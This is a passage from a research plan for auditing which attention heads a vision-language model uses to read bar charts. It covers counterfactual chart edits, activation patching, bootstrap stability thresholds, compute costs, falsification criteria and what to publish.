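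Every chart has two edited versions. One swaps the tallest bar with another, which changes the correct answer, and the other swaps two shorter bars, which leaves the answer the same. The question has twelve wordings, six for each half, and the test wordings include at least one sentence pattern that is absent from the other six.

**Behavior.** The auditor runs each test chart in five versions: the original, both edits, a blank image, and the numbers as text. The auditor then computes the premium defined by Lotfinia and colleagues, which measures whether answers change more often when the correct answer does. Counting how often the model gives the new correct answer is a stricter test. The blank image tests whether the questions can be answered without the chart. Such checks are worthwhile even for established benchmarks. Kadir and Sonntag converted seven and had to set aside three because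 of leaks.

To score each head, the auditor patches in its output from the answer-changing version of the input and records how far the logit difference moves toward the new answer. The two versions have the same number of tokens in the same order, so one run can patch the head at every position, which also catches heads that act before the last token. The auditor then repeats the scoring, replacing each head's output with its average, to see whether this second intervention selects the same heads.

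**Stability.** The auditor draws 200 bootstrap resamples from the stored scores, sampling whole charts and keeping each chart's six wordings together because answers about the same chart are not independent.

To test necessity, the auditor takes the top 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 heads by patching score and replaces each set's outputs with both interventions, using the test charts and test wordings. Each set is compared with 99 random sets of the same size, matched by layer and by attention to the image, as Kadir and Sonntag recommend. The main test uses 20 heads, a number fixed in advance. The selected set must do more damage than at least 95 of the 99 random sets under both interventions. The main test also includes two control questions, one about the chart's title and one that can be answered from the prompt's text.

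| Step | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 200 charts × 5 versions × 6 wordings | 6,000 |
| Ordinary runs for scoring | 200 charts × 2 versions × 6 wordings | 2,400 |
| Head scores | 200 charts × 6 wordings × 784 heads × 2 interventions | 1,881,600 |
| Bootstrap | reuses stored scores | 0 |
| Selected and random sets | 200 charts × 6 wordings × 5 sizes × 2 interventions × 100 sets | 1,200,000 |
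| Control questions, ordinary runs | 200 charts × 6 wordings × 2 questions × 2 versions | 4,800 |
| Control questions, selected sets | 200 charts × 6 wordings × 2 questions × 5 sizes × 2 interventions | 24,000 |
| Total | | 3,118,800 |

At the rate Kim and colleagues reported, about 0.8 GPU hours per 10,000 runs, the whole plan would take around 250 GPU hours, and probably more because charts need a higher resolution and therefore more image tokens. The behavioral step, which accounts for one run in 520, would take about half an hour and is enough to settle the first claim.

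### How stable is stable enough?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum Jaccard index of 0.8, averaged over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They did not derive this threshold from theory or from the consequences of getting a circuit wrong, and they meant it for connections between components, not lists of heads.

For a list of 20 heads, two resamples must share about 18 to meet the threshold. This can reject a list that is mostly stable. Suppose 16 heads appear in every resample, and the other four come from a pool of 12 nearly tied heads. The average Jaccard index is then about 0.77, so the list fails. If the auditor had listed only the top 16 heads, the index would have been 1.

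A useless list of heads can also pass the threshold. The heads that Kadir and Sonntag identified from attention at the last token would pass easily, yet blocking them did no harm.

In the chart audit, the auditor should therefore use the threshold only to decide how to word the result. Above 0.8, the auditor can name the set of heads. Below 0.8, the auditor should name only the heads that appear in nearly every resample and give the selection rate for each of the others.

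### Which results would defeat the claim?

The auditor should write down the answer before running the test charts, just as Lotfinia and colleagues fixed their rule for classifying models before running the opposite-answer swap.

| Result on the test charts | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Answers change no more often when the correct answer changes than when it stays the same | The model does not read these charts, whatever the head scores are |
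| Answers follow the chart, but the selected heads do no more damage than random sets | The model reads the charts, but the list does not show how |
| The selected heads do more damage, but reading the title suffers as much | The heads carry image information in general, not the heights of the bars |
| The question that the prompt's text answers suffers as much | The damage is generic |
| The effect appears only with familiar sentence patterns | The claim about heads covers only those patterns |
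| The effect appears with only one of the two replacement values | The claim about heads fails as stated, and the report should give both results |

The first row invalidates both claims. The others affect only the second, because a model can read charts through heads that the auditor failed to find. If only the second claim fails, the auditor could look for heads with backups by removing many heads at once, as Kim and colleagues did. The auditor would then need new test charts to check the new list.

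A positive result would also be limited to bar charts without printed numbers, questions about the largest value, and this version of the model. To extend it to line charts or questions about trends, the auditor could first test the same 20 heads on the new charts, which takes far fewer runs than a new search. With 200 new charts, six wordings, two interventions and 99 random sets, the test would take about 240,000 runs. If the heads matter there as well, the auditor has evidence of a more general chart-reading mechanism. If they don't, the list applies to only one type of chart, but the behavioral test still shows whether the model can read the other type.

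Whatever the outcome, other people can check it only if the auditor publishes enough detail. Kadir and Sonntag ask researchers to state the question, the picture collection and the token positions behind any list of heads, and Méloux and colleagues ask them to justify their analysis settings and disclose results that appear only under particular ones. For the chart audit, that means publishing the following:

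- the plotting program and all twelve wordings
- the exact model version, the token positions and the replacement values
- every head's score, with its uncertainty and selection rate
- the damage done by each selected set and each random set, at all five sizes
- any analysis that the auditor tried and dropped
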